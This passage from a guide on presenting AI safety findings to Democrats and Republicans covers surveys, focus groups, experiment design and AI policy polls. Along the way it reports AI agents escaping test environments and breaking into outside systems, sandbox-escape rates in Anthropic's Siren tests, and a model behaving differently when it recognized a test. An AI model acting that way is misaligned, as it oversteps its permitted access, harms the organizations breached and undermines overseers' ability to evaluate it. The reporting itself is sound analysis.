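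A long discussion may also persuade people when a single sentence does not. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, after which the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

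About 180 people attended, and 89 could be matched across the two surveys. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with newcomers to the subject changing their estimates most, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another.

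| How much people had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

These people had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction, and before the talk their estimates were already far higher than most AI researchers' estimates in a 2023 survey. Some may also have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted. Kestin and Soares did not ask about party and had no comparison group. Their survey is little help in predicting how Carol, the bookkeeper from Ohio, would respond to the same talk, but it is some evidence that people can engage with arguments about extinction when they have an hour and can ask questions.

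The two studies also measured different things. Trippenbach and colleagues asked what people found motivating, while Kestin and Soares asked what people believed, which depends on what they found credible. Carol finds the report of the Hugging Face attack credible, but it doesn't motivate her because she cares more about prices. Someone else might hear that a chatbot harmed a child and call a senator without checking whether the story was true.

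Even a motivating message may not lead to action. In focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action. They often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The message about jobs still won the survey, in which people only had to choose between sentences.

Someone who wants a fair hearing should put credibility first. That usually means opening with the finding in plain words and then explaining why it might matter to the audience.

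### An event or an authority

A speaker can support a warning by describing something that happened or by naming an important person who is worried. Engagious, a message-testing company, tried both. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, on July 28 and 29 and on August 13 and 20, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message.

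In July, the script argued that people should worry about a catastrophe because the AI executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, the full extent of the Hugging Face attack had become public, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of how an OpenAI model had left its test environment and broken into other systems. Most participants had not heard about the attack, and many were horrified. Both conservatives and liberals now found catastrophic risks more plausible.

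The conservatives responded to the executives much like Ben, who expects AI companies to tell frightening stories whether or not they are true. Perhaps surprisingly, including Musk, a Trump ally, did not help. But the script named all three men together, so the groups cannot show what conservatives would have thought of a warning from Musk alone.

These results are weak evidence that the incident itself made the difference. Focus groups are small, and one horrified participant can influence the rest. Engagious did not randomly assign people to hear about the executives or the incident. Between rounds, it also replaced the script's claim that AI makes people dumber, which users of AI didn't believe about themselves, with the claim that AI is dehumanizing, and added an acknowledgment that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes, or news between the rounds, could have made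 the second script more persuasive.

There is still good reason to cite an event rather than an executive's warning, because an attack shows that an AI system can do a particular kind of harm, while a warning shows only that the executive is worried or wants to seem worried. A report of an event needs a trustworthy source too, but it makes a factual claim that somebody could check.

A speaker can also mislead people by describing an event loosely. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) covers incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, in which its models got into the systems of three organizations. The people who set up the tests had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, although the instructions told the models they had no access. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. "AI escaped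 onto the internet" is therefore a fair summary of the OpenAI incident but not of the Anthropic ones. A skeptic who noticed the error could reasonably wonder what else the speaker had exaggerated.

Comparisons with films carry a similar risk. After the August script acknowledged that the subject sounded like a Hollywood film, participants brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Engagious suggests that this gave them a familiar reference point. Trippenbach and colleagues agree that films help people imagine a loss of control, but worry that films also mix killer robots and heroes into a serious debate. A speaker describing the computer break-in at Hugging Face can admit that it sounds like science fiction without comparing it to *Terminator*, in which machines try to exterminate humanity.

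### Using popular harms to introduce other dangers

Engagious planned to start with problems that already worried its audience, "harness that credibility" and then introduce catastrophic risks. Both rounds followed this order, so they can't show whether another order would have worked better. The August script first covered jobs, data centers, children and privacy, then the Hugging Face attack, then future catastrophes, and finally government action.

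One objection to this approach is that it misrepresents the research. Suppose a researcher has studied whether AI agents stay inside their test environments, but opens her talk with layoffs and chatbots that harm teenagers. Her audience may think she has found something out about jobs or children, and may then support a law for reasons unrelated to her evidence. Agreeing that chatbots can hurt children is also no reason to believe that an AI model will break out of a test, so the credibility that Engagious hoped to harness does not extend to her research.

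Trippenbach and colleagues reply that everyday concerns can make AI a higher political priority and create demand for "structural measures" that also reduce its other risks. This is plausible for some policies. A rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents could cover both a chatbot that encouraged a teenager to hurt himself and an agent that hacked into a company. But a ban on chatbots for children would do nothing to secure an AI laboratory, and a tax on automation might do little more. Legislators could satisfy a public worried about jobs and children without addressing the more extreme dangers.

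The reply also concerns whether the approach would work politically, so it doesn't answer the complaint that listeners would misunderstand the research. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harm partly because of the *availability heuristic*, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of an example. They note that the suicide of a teenager who had used a chatbot may lead people to overestimate how common such deaths are. A campaigner may see that overestimate as an opportunity, but someone who wants people to weigh the evidence fairly has to correct it by saying how common the harm is, or that nobody knows.

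The objection is much weaker when the popular harm is the one the researchers studied. A campaigner who believes that jobs matter most to an audience can honestly lead with a finding about jobs. A speaker can also mention several harms if she makes clear which ones her evidence covers. The researcher in the example might say, "Many of you are worried about jobs. My research is about a different question, whether AI agents stay where people put them." She would lose some of the credibility that Engagious wanted to borrow, but her listeners could not later accuse her of misleading them.

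### How to state uncertainty

An audience learns very little about how likely something is from words such as "could" and "may". "AI could escape human control" is true whether the chance is one in a million or nine in ten. A number is usually better, provided the speaker explains what was measured and under what conditions.

Forecasts of extinction can sound alarming or reassuring depending on which number is reported. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which 1,321 people gave a median answer of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The average was higher because some researchers gave much higher estimates than the rest. A writer could frighten people by saying that the average AI researcher sees a one-in-six chance of catastrophe, or calm them by saying that the typical researcher sees one in twenty. A fairer sentence would be "At least half of the researchers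 put the chance at 5% or less, but some put it much higher, and the average was 16%." It should also mention that the question included permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, and that the survey is from 2023.

Leaving out a condition can change the meaning of a forecast. Respondents to the Harvard survey were asked to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". A person who answered 70% might think the danger much smaller if governments intervened. "Harvard audience sees 70% chance of extinction" would be wrong because it leaves out both the assumption and the possibility of disempowerment.

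Speakers may fear that admitting uncertainty will make people ignore them, but DiGiuseppe and Robison's general warning about bias did not detectably make ChatGPT less persuasive. Overconfidence may be the greater danger. The share of people who were very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% before the Harvard event to 28% after it, and confidence rose most, on average, among those who had known little about the subject. Kestin and Soares interpret this as greater clarity. But nobody at the event could check the forecast, and experts disagree widely about it, so it is not obvious that an hour's discussion should make newcomers more certain.

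It also helps to separate what researchers observed from what they infer. "The model used a password it had not been given" is an observation, while "The model would do the same in a hospital" is a prediction. A reader who doubts the prediction might still accept the observation, but only if the writer keeps the two separate.

### Whether to name a policy

In the Engagious groups, conservatives were "grudgingly willing" to accept government regulation after hearing about present and future dangers. They responded better to specific measures than to "more regulation", because they distrusted bureaucracy. The script proposed six measures:

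- The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks.
- AI laboratories would have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies would need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips.
- States could pass AI safety laws if Congress did nothing.
- Citizens would have more say over data centers.

Liberals liked the specific measures as well, but some doubted that companies would obey them or that the government would enforce them competently. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Some conservative men doubted that American rules would restrain China, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. A speaker who names a policy should be ready for questions about enforcement and about China, whichever party the audience supports.

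Specific measures are easier to judge as well as more popular. "More regulation" could mean a two-page incident report or a ban on new models, and people who distrust the government may assume the worst. With a specific measure, Carol can ask who would pay for it and whether it would have prevented the incident she has just heard about. But the Engagious groups heard the six measures in a script designed to support them, so their approval doesn't show what people would think after hearing the costs.

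Not every finding needs a policy attached. Campbell and Kay's experiments on solution aversion suggest that attaching one can make the finding harder to believe for people who dislike the policy. The safest course is to present the finding first and let people ask questions about it, then discuss policy separately. A speaker doesn't have to frighten people to interest them in a policy, since participants in July supported the six measures whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe.

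If the audience asks what should be done, the speaker can name a measure that the evidence bears on directly. For example, Anthropic reached two of the three organizations whose systems its models had entered, and neither had noticed the activity. That is a fairly good argument for requiring companies to report such incidents, because the victims may not otherwise find out, but a much weaker one for stricter controls on chips.

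### One result, written three ways

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 with the results of a test involving *sandboxes*, isolated environments that limit which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandboxes to see what its models would do. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used material from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5, an earlier model.

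A model can reach outside its sandbox without using what it finds, so reporting that Mythos 5.2 "escaped" 3.1% of the time could mislead readers. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a related test in which Anthropic counted these two steps separately. The models received routine software tasks in weakened sandboxes, with something outside that would help, such as a file or a password. The "newer models" in the table are Mythos 5.2 and the three Claude 5.5 models.

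| Test | What Anthropic counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Test reported with the release of Mythos 5.2 | Using material from outside the sandbox | Mythos 5: 39%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |
| Siren | Reaching outside the sandbox | Newer models: 21% to 32% |
| Siren | Using outside material in a way no reasonable reading of the task allowed | Mythos 5: 25.8%; newer models: 0.6% to 1.6% |

Journalists could write very different headlines about these results. Kovacs (2026) chose *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, and Pogorelec (2026) chose *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Two weeks later, a post about Siren on the technology site Slashdot had the more sinister title *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026).

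An alarming version of the release result might read:

> Anthropic's most powerful AI still breaks the rules. In the company's own tests, it tried dozens of times to get files and passwords that were off limits. Nobody knows how often it does this in the real world.

Most of this is defensible, since 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is about 56. But readers cannot tell whether the model did this in 56 scenarios out of 60 or out of a million. They also don't learn that Anthropic weakened the sandboxes on purpose, or that Mythos 5 would have used outside material in about 700 of the same 1,800 scenarios. The word "still" hides a large improvement. The last sentence describes a real limit of the test, but in a way that implies the worst is already happening.

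A dismissive version might read:

> Anthropic tested whether its AI would leave if given the chance, and 97% of the time it stayed, which discredits another AI scare story.

The first sentence is wrong, because a model that reached outside and used nothing would not count towards the 3.1%. In Siren, the newer models reached outside in at least a fifth of scenarios. The second sentence doesn't follow, because the 39% for Mythos 5 suggests that people had good reason to worry about the earlier model, and a better result for one company's new model isn't evidence about other companies' models.

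A fair version could be only a little longer:

> Anthropic tested whether its own AI models would use files or passwords from outside the area they were supposed to work in. It ran more than 1,800 scenarios with deliberately weakened security. Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for an earlier model, Mythos 5. The result does not show how often this happens in ordinary use, and the new model may have done better partly because it recognized that it was being tested.

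The warning about recognizing a test is based on a separate audit of the model's behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that in 43% of the audit's transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changes the model's behavior. Because the audit was not the sandbox test, "may" is the right word, though vague.

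Readers like Ben need to be told who ran the test. He may discount the 3.1%, because it makes Anthropic's new product look safe, and give more weight to the 39%, which makes an older product look bad. A presenter should not try to reassure him by citing *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which tentatively agrees that the risk from the model's misbehavior is low. Mowshowitz is independent of Anthropic and disputes another of its risk judgments, but he reviewed the company's document and did not repeat its test.

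The fair version leaves out extinction, China and regulation because the test did not examine them. It also leaves out why Anthropic's newer models did better. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, an article for the Chinese site DoNews, that Anthropic has not fully established the reason, though it thinks training on boundaries may have helped. A presenter who said that Anthropic had "fixed" the problem would be claiming to know more than the company does.

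Many readers will see only a headline or a single sentence. A short version could be "In a test with deliberately weakened security, Anthropic's new AI model used things outside its limits in 3% of cases, down from 39% for an earlier model, the company says." This keeps the rates, the main condition and the source, but leaves out the warning about ordinary use, which should go in the next sentence if there is one.

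Some listeners will ask what can be done, and Siren describes a measure that requires no new law. Faisal reports that describing the sandbox to the models and giving them six plain rules about its boundaries made them 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. Republicans who dislike regulation and Democrats who distrust the regulators could both welcome that. But the presenter would have to add, as Anthropic does, that such instructions are no substitute for a secure sandbox.

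## Testing a message on supporters of both parties

Even with a fair description of a finding, a presenter has to guess how Democrats and Republicans will react to it. Focus groups like those Engagious runs are a good way to form guesses, but checking them requires a randomized test. Researchers randomly assign people to read different versions of the description, then compare their answers to the same questions. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the difference can be attributed to the wording.

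### Designing the test

Suppose a campaigner wants to know whether mentioning a proposed law makes people doubt the report of the Hugging Face attack, as the experiments on solution aversion suggest it would. She writes two accounts of the attack, each about 100 words, that are identical except that one adds, "One proposed response is a law requiring companies to report such attacks." If she also changed the headline or mentioned a senator, she couldn't tell which change had affected people's belief in the report.

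A control group is necessary because people change their answers even when nobody has tried to persuade them. This group reads something unrelated of about the same length. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzed tests in which the control group watched a public service video, on topics such as smoking or texting while driving. In a study described in Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025), more than 3,000 people rated their opinions on immigration, climate and transgender rights, read an argument against their own view and rated them again. About 30% of the attempts to persuade succeeded and around 11% backfired. The researchers also asked 500 people the questions twice without showing them an argument, to measure how much opinions changed anyway.

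Everyone should state their party before reading anything. Otherwise the message might lead some annoyed Republicans to call themselves independents, and the remaining Republicans would no longer be comparable with those in the control group. Knowing people's party in advance also lets the campaigner randomize separately within each party, so every version gets equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

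After the message, participants answer separate questions about the five beliefs (finding, source, danger, urgency and policy). The question about whether the attack happened should come first, before participants start thinking about policy. It should include false statements alongside the true one, such as a claim that the agents shut down a hospital, because someone who has only become more willing to believe bad news about AI will accept the false statements too.

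The campaigner should publish her plan of analysis before collecting any data, which researchers call preregistration. With five beliefs, two versions and two parties, she can make 20 comparisons with the control group. Even if neither version had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would look statistically significant is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

if the comparisons are independent of one another. The plan should therefore name one main comparison. It should also settle how to count independents who lean to a party, and whose answers to throw out.

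Researchers now discard some survey answers because AI agents fill in surveys for money. DiGiuseppe and Robison removed respondents who said they were AI agents. At the end of the survey, they also offered an optional coding task, which few humans attempt, and excluded respondents who finished it in under seven seconds.

People who quit partway through can also distort the result. If the sentence about a law drives away the Republicans it irritates most, the version containing it will look better than it is. Hewitt and colleagues had complete records for 22 tests, in which about 4% of people left after seeing a video. Only one of those tests showed a significant effect of the choice of video on who finished.

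Finally, the campaigner should put the same questions to the same people some weeks later, without showing them the message again.

### How many people it takes

Suppose half the control group believes the report, and the campaigner wants to be able to detect a rise to 55%. With *n* people in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.50 × 0.50/*n* + 0.55 × 0.45/*n*) = √(0.4975/*n*)

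By the usual 5% standard, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. *Power* is the chance that a test will detect an effect that really exists. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, luck would push the estimate below the threshold half the time. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors higher, which makes 2.80 in all. Setting 5 points equal to 2.80 standard errors gives

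*n* = 2.80² × 0.4975 / 0.05² ≈ 1,560

people in each group, or about 3,120 altogether.

Finding out whether the message works *better* in one party takes far more. The campaigner has to estimate the effect among Republicans, estimate it among Democrats and subtract. There are now four groups, and *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, shows that the uncertainty in all four adds up. Near 50%, each group contributes about 0.25/*n* to the variance, so detecting a 5-point difference between the parties' effects requires

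*n* = 2.80² × (4 × 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 3,140

people in each of the four groups, some 12,500 in all. They should be evenly divided, because the smallest group contributes the most uncertainty. With 2,000 Republicans and 10,500 Democrats, power would fall from 80% to about 54%.

The number of participants needed also depends on how the parties differ. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction*, a methods paper, distinguishes effects that reverse in one group from those that disappear or shrink. The costs in the table are based on $2.50 per person, the figure Hewitt and colleagues give for testing campaign advertisements.

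| Effect in one party | Effect in the other | Difference | People needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +5 points | −5 points | 10 points | 3,100 | $7,800 |
| +5 points | None | 5 points | 12,500 | $31,000 |
| +5 points | +2.5 points | 2.5 points | 50,000 | $125,000 |

A small campaign can therefore afford to find out whether a message backfires badly among one party's supporters, but probably not whether it works somewhat less well among them. It can save money by asking the main question both before and after people see the message. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, the test needs about half as many people, though asking beforehand may alert them to what the test is about.

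The follow-up survey needs a larger sample than the first one, because effects fade. If half of a 5-point effect remains, detecting it takes about 6,260 people in each of two groups. If 30% of respondents don't come back, the campaigner has to start with about 8,900 in each group.

### "It works with Republicans but not Democrats"

Small tests often produce this headline by luck. Suppose a message raises belief by exactly 5 points in both parties, and a pollster tests it on 1,000 people, with 250 in each of the four groups. The chance of a significant result is then only about 20% in each party. The test will find a significant effect in both parties 4% of the time, and in just one of them

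2 × 0.20 × 0.80 = 32%

of the time. So the pollster is eight times as likely to report that the message works in one party only as to report the truth. A larger sample does not necessarily help. With 80% power in each party, the chance of a significant result in exactly one is 2 × 0.80 × 0.20, which is again 32%.

The mistake is to compare two verdicts ("significant" and "not significant") instead of two effects. Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, reports an experiment that could easily have led someone into it. Some of 518 policy professionals read a newspaper article in which Rand Paul, a Republican senator, argued for a flat tax. On a seven-point scale, the article raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans, with a standard error of 0.25, and by 0.29 among Democrats, with a standard error of 0.20. Only the Republican effect is significant. But the difference between the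 two is 0.23 points, and its margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.63

so the experiment gives no good reason to think the article worked better on Republicans.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, lists this faulty comparison as one reason so many small studies seem to find differences between groups. It ranks another reason higher: researchers keep dividing people in different ways until they get a statistically significant result.

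Even a correct comparison can mislead if the sample is small. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes a hypothetical study with 80% power to detect an overall effect. The study has only about 10% power to detect a difference between two equal groups that is half as large as that effect. An estimate would have to be at least 2.8 times the true difference to be statistically significant, so a significant result would greatly exaggerate the difference.

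### What large collections of experiments show

Coppock's book draws on 23 experiments on topics such as gun control, immigration, free trade and the minimum wage. Information moved people's views toward the position it supported, regardless of their party, usually by about 5 percentage points. None of the experiments produced a backlash. Coppock thinks other researchers have expected one because they confuse disliking a message with being unmoved by it. If he is right, a focus group may dislike a message and still be persuaded by it.

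Supporters of both parties can move in parallel but by different amounts. In a version of the flat-tax experiment with 860 people recruited online, some of whom read no article, Paul's article moved Republicans 1.13 points and Democrats 0.54, a difference slightly too large to put down to chance. The article identified Paul as a Republican, which may have contributed to the difference. When both parties move by the same amount, the gap between them stays the same size. That counts as success if the goal is for both parties to weigh a finding fairly, but not if the goal is to close the gap.

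The effects were largely temporary, with a third to a half remaining after ten days. In the only study where Coppock followed people for 30 days, the effect had faded by the tenth day and did not fade further.

Choosing the better of two effective messages is harder than finding one that works. Hewitt and colleagues obtained every test of candidate advertisements that one company, Swayable, ran for Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns in the 2018 and 2020 elections, so the campaigns could not hide the failures. The 146 experiments covered 617 advertisements and about 500,000 respondents. The average advertisement shifted voting intentions by 2.3 points in 2018, 1.2 points in the down-ballot races of 2020 and 0.8 points in that year's presidential race. The true effects varied around those averages with standard deviations of 1.4, 0.5 and 0.3 points. (*Errata for How Experiments Help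 Campaigns Persuade Voters* corrects the first of these from 1.5 to 1.4.) It was therefore common for one advertisement to be 50% more persuasive than another.

Hardly anything predicted which advertisements would do better. The researchers coded each one for features such as whether it was negative, offered new facts, stirred up anger or featured ordinary people. Some of these features seemed to help in one set of elections and then made no difference, or did harm, in the next. The advertisements' effects were broadly similar for supporters of both parties, though somewhat larger among independents. These results are a good reason to distrust any consultant's rule about what persuades Republicans, and to test messages. But a small test won't identify the better message, because a simple comparison of percentages would need about 39,000 people in each group to tell apart two messages whose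 effects differ by 1 percentage point.

These experiments mostly show people one message in isolation. In a 2010 study, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing messages on topics including the Patriot Act, the American anti-terrorism law. Opposing messages tended to cancel out when people received them together. When the messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the earlier one had faded. But people who thought hard about the first message tended to stick with it.

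### How far this applies to AI

The direction of the effects probably carries over to AI. Coppock's studies cover varied topics, *Partisans’ receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* covers 24 more policy issues, and Battiston and colleagues' statements about AI and jobs affected people of different ideologies similarly. A campaigner should assume by default that a clear account of a model test will move Democrats and Republicans in the same direction, unless there is strong evidence otherwise.

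That assumption applies to the information in a message but not to any party cue that comes with it. Coppock excludes cues because learning that Republicans in Congress support a bill usually makes Republicans more supportive of it and Democrats less. News about AI safety research often mentions Trump's talk of a hoax or Sanders's bill, so an account that moves both parties in a survey could divide them when they see it on television.

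The size of the effects is harder to predict. Advertisements moved people least in the presidential race, where voters already knew the candidates. AI safety research is much less familiar, so a first message might shift opinion by more than the usual few points, with an effect that fades quickly. Most of the earlier experiments also measured support for a policy or candidate, and belief in a factual finding may not respond the same way.

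Rankings of messages carry over less well than other findings. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, the research group Social Change Lab ran a preregistered trial on 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Messages about extinction did less to make people willing to act than messages about any other AI harm. That matches Trippenbach and colleagues' American ranking, but both results predate the Hugging Face attack. If what worked in 2018 failed in 2020, rankings from before the attack need to be tested again.

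### Recognizing a failure

A message can raise worry while making people less accurate. Suppose a campaigner tests the alarming and fair accounts of Anthropic's sandbox result, and asks participants how often the new model used material from outside its limits. The correct answer is in fewer than one scenario in ten. In this example, 30% of the control group answer correctly, compared with 71% of those who read the fair version and 22% of those who read the alarming version, who are also the most worried. A campaigner who measured only worry would have chosen the alarming version.

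If a message persuades supporters of one party but backfires with supporters of the other, its overall effect may be close to zero, and it may seem to have had little effect on anyone. The campaigner can see the backfire only by looking at each party's results separately. Information rarely moves the two parties in opposite directions, so the campaigner should first reread the text for a party cue, perhaps a politician's name or a phrase that one side uses.

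Some effects disappear when an opponent replies. The campaigner can test for this by showing half of each group a reply, such as "Anthropic weakened the security on purpose." The alarming version left this fact out, so many of its readers would presumably stop believing the rest, whereas the fair version had already included it. Showing the reply to some people a week later would be a harder and more realistic test, given what Chong and Druckman found about timing. If a reply weakens the message's effect, the audience is not always at fault, because people *should* change their minds when a reply is true and relevant.

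People may also fail to act on their stated intentions. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, almost 43% of people said they would sign a petition, but about 3% did. A test can avoid this problem by recording real signatures, as *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) did with 14,779 British adults who talked to an AI model about causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the larger of its two studies, a conversation meant to persuade raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed people's opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 in one study and 0.18 in the other.

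Those correlations compare only 15 and 8 versions of the conversation, so a fairly strong relationship could have gone undetected. However, conversations full of facts about the issue were among the best at changing opinions and the worst at producing signatures, though they still raised signing by 16.2 points. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A campaigner who picks the message that produces the most signatures may therefore be picking the one that best motivates her existing supporters.

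## Forming a policy coalition across parties

A message can persuade supporters of both parties without producing a law. Majorities of both parties wanted caution on AI in 2026, and 11 AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Turning shared concern into law requires a measure that most people in both parties support, voters who care enough to reward politicians for it, and politicians who will defy their party's leaders. It also helps to know in advance what would split the coalition.

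### Measures that majorities of both parties support

A coalition depends more on having majority support within each party than on the size of the gap between them. A measure backed by 90% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans has a good chance of winning votes from both parties despite the 30-point gap, whereas one backed by 40% of each has little chance.

Several polls from 2025 and 2026 asked about AI policy. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, describes a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll. The Star-Telegram covers a poll by the campaign group AIPI, and POLITICO's May 2026 poll compares Harris voters with Trump voters.

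| Poll | Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Massachusetts, April 2025 | The government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% |
| AIPI, June 2026 | The government should formally review the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | 64% |
| POLITICO, May 2026 | The federal government, not the states, should set AI rules | 51% (Harris voters) | 59% (Trump voters) |

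The AIPI poll is fairly strong evidence of majority support among Republicans. If about 350 of its 1,007 respondents were Republicans, the margin of error for the 64% is about 7 points after weighting. The Massachusetts poll is weaker evidence. If it included 400 Republicans, which is a guess, the margin would be at least 5 points, so true support could be slightly under half.

Eichen and colleagues describe the parties as "of one mind" on regulation, which overstates their agreement, given the 12-point gap between them. They also found that party made no significant difference once they accounted for education, income, ideology and other characteristics. But ideology is a large part of what separates Democrats from Republicans, so holding it constant removes much of the difference they were testing for. A senator who wants to know how voters will react needs the unadjusted figures.

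"Strict" regulation could also mean many things. AIPI's question was more specific, but it didn't say who would review the models or how long a review might delay them. POLITICO found that only 13% of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide. About three-quarters wanted either strict rules or broad principles for companies to work out. Someone who chose broad principles might be satisfied with the voluntary accord that Trump later announced. The 13% figure is good evidence that most Trump voters don't want an unregulated industry, but it doesn't show which law they would accept.

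Making AI companies pay for harm is one of the more promising measures. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, the same brief that tested the pope's words on AI, surveyed almost 6,200 people. They concentrated on Michigan and five states that vote Republican: Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah. Nationally, about 80% wanted Congress to make AI companies legally liable for harm to children. The researchers also asked when a company should face major fines or penalties:

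| What the AI did | Voters who wanted major penalties |
|---|---|
| Convinced a depressed teenager to commit suicide | 70% |
| Gave instructions to a terrorist | 70% |
| Went rogue and shut down a power plant | 69% |
| Caused a major error in a legal case | 58% |
| Gave a student incorrect study help | 43% |

Support for penalties in the Republican states was generally a few points above the national figures for the most serious harms. People did not approve every penalty, which suggests they thought about the cases. Penalties for an AI system that goes rogue were about as popular as penalties for one that harms a teenager, so a campaigner worried about loss of control may not need to rely on another cause for support. Carol, the bookkeeper from Ohio, would support liability even though she opposes a ban on superintelligence.

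The survey's results call for some caution because of its sponsor, since the brief accuses Republican leaders of trying to "jam" preemption into other bills. Toscano and Stone say they tried to word the questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favored the AI industry. But respondents received no information about how liability might affect prices or small developers.

In another experiment in the brief, Toscano and Stone randomly told each voter that a Democratic or Republican candidate supported one of three policies: liability for harm to children, limits on state AI laws, or faster permits for power plants that supply data centers. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, Republican candidates who supported limits on state laws became less popular even with Republican-aligned voters. In states that vote Democratic, such candidates became more popular with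 Republican-aligned voters.

This could matter a great deal to Republicans in Congress, but it needs repeating. The researchers divided the country into three groups of states after noticing that Republicans in their chosen states differed from Republicans elsewhere. With three groups of states, two parties of candidate, two groups of voters and three policies, there were

3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36

results to examine, and about two of them would look statistically significant by luck alone. The institute's own summary, *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, is also stronger than the evidence, since the brief found at most "extremely modest" effects for data center power in those states.

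Polls on preemption are especially easy to misuse. A supporter could quote POLITICO's finding that 59% of Trump voters want the federal government to set the rules. An opponent could quote Toscano and Stone's finding that 62% of voters think states should be free to regulate AI in businesses and homes. Both findings can be true, because a person can want a national law without wanting Congress to cancel existing state laws. A fair question would include the federal rules and the state laws they would replace.

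### Whether voters care enough

Politicians can safely ignore a popular measure if it doesn't affect how anyone votes. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reported in July that voters most wanted candidates to talk about economic issues, especially prices. In the same Pew survey, 49% of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, close to the shares who were very concerned about the price of electricity (54%) and gas (56%). However, more people will express concern about AI when a question names it than when they can choose their own subject.

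In the survey, 51% of adults also agreed with neither party on AI policy. On economic policy, 37% agreed with the Democrats and 36% with the Republicans, so at most 27% chose neither. Some of the 51% may dislike both parties' proposals on AI, and others may not know what they are. Neither party had won over most adults on AI policy in July, so both still had a chance to do so.

An exit poll suggests that AI had become much more important to voters by November, but it doesn't show how many votes AI changed. According to Gage, 56% of voters told NBC that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Someone who has voted Democratic for 30 years can call AI a major factor and still vote as they would have without it. The question also combined AI with data centers, which people may oppose because of their electricity bills. The poll is compatible with two accounts of the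 election. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology.

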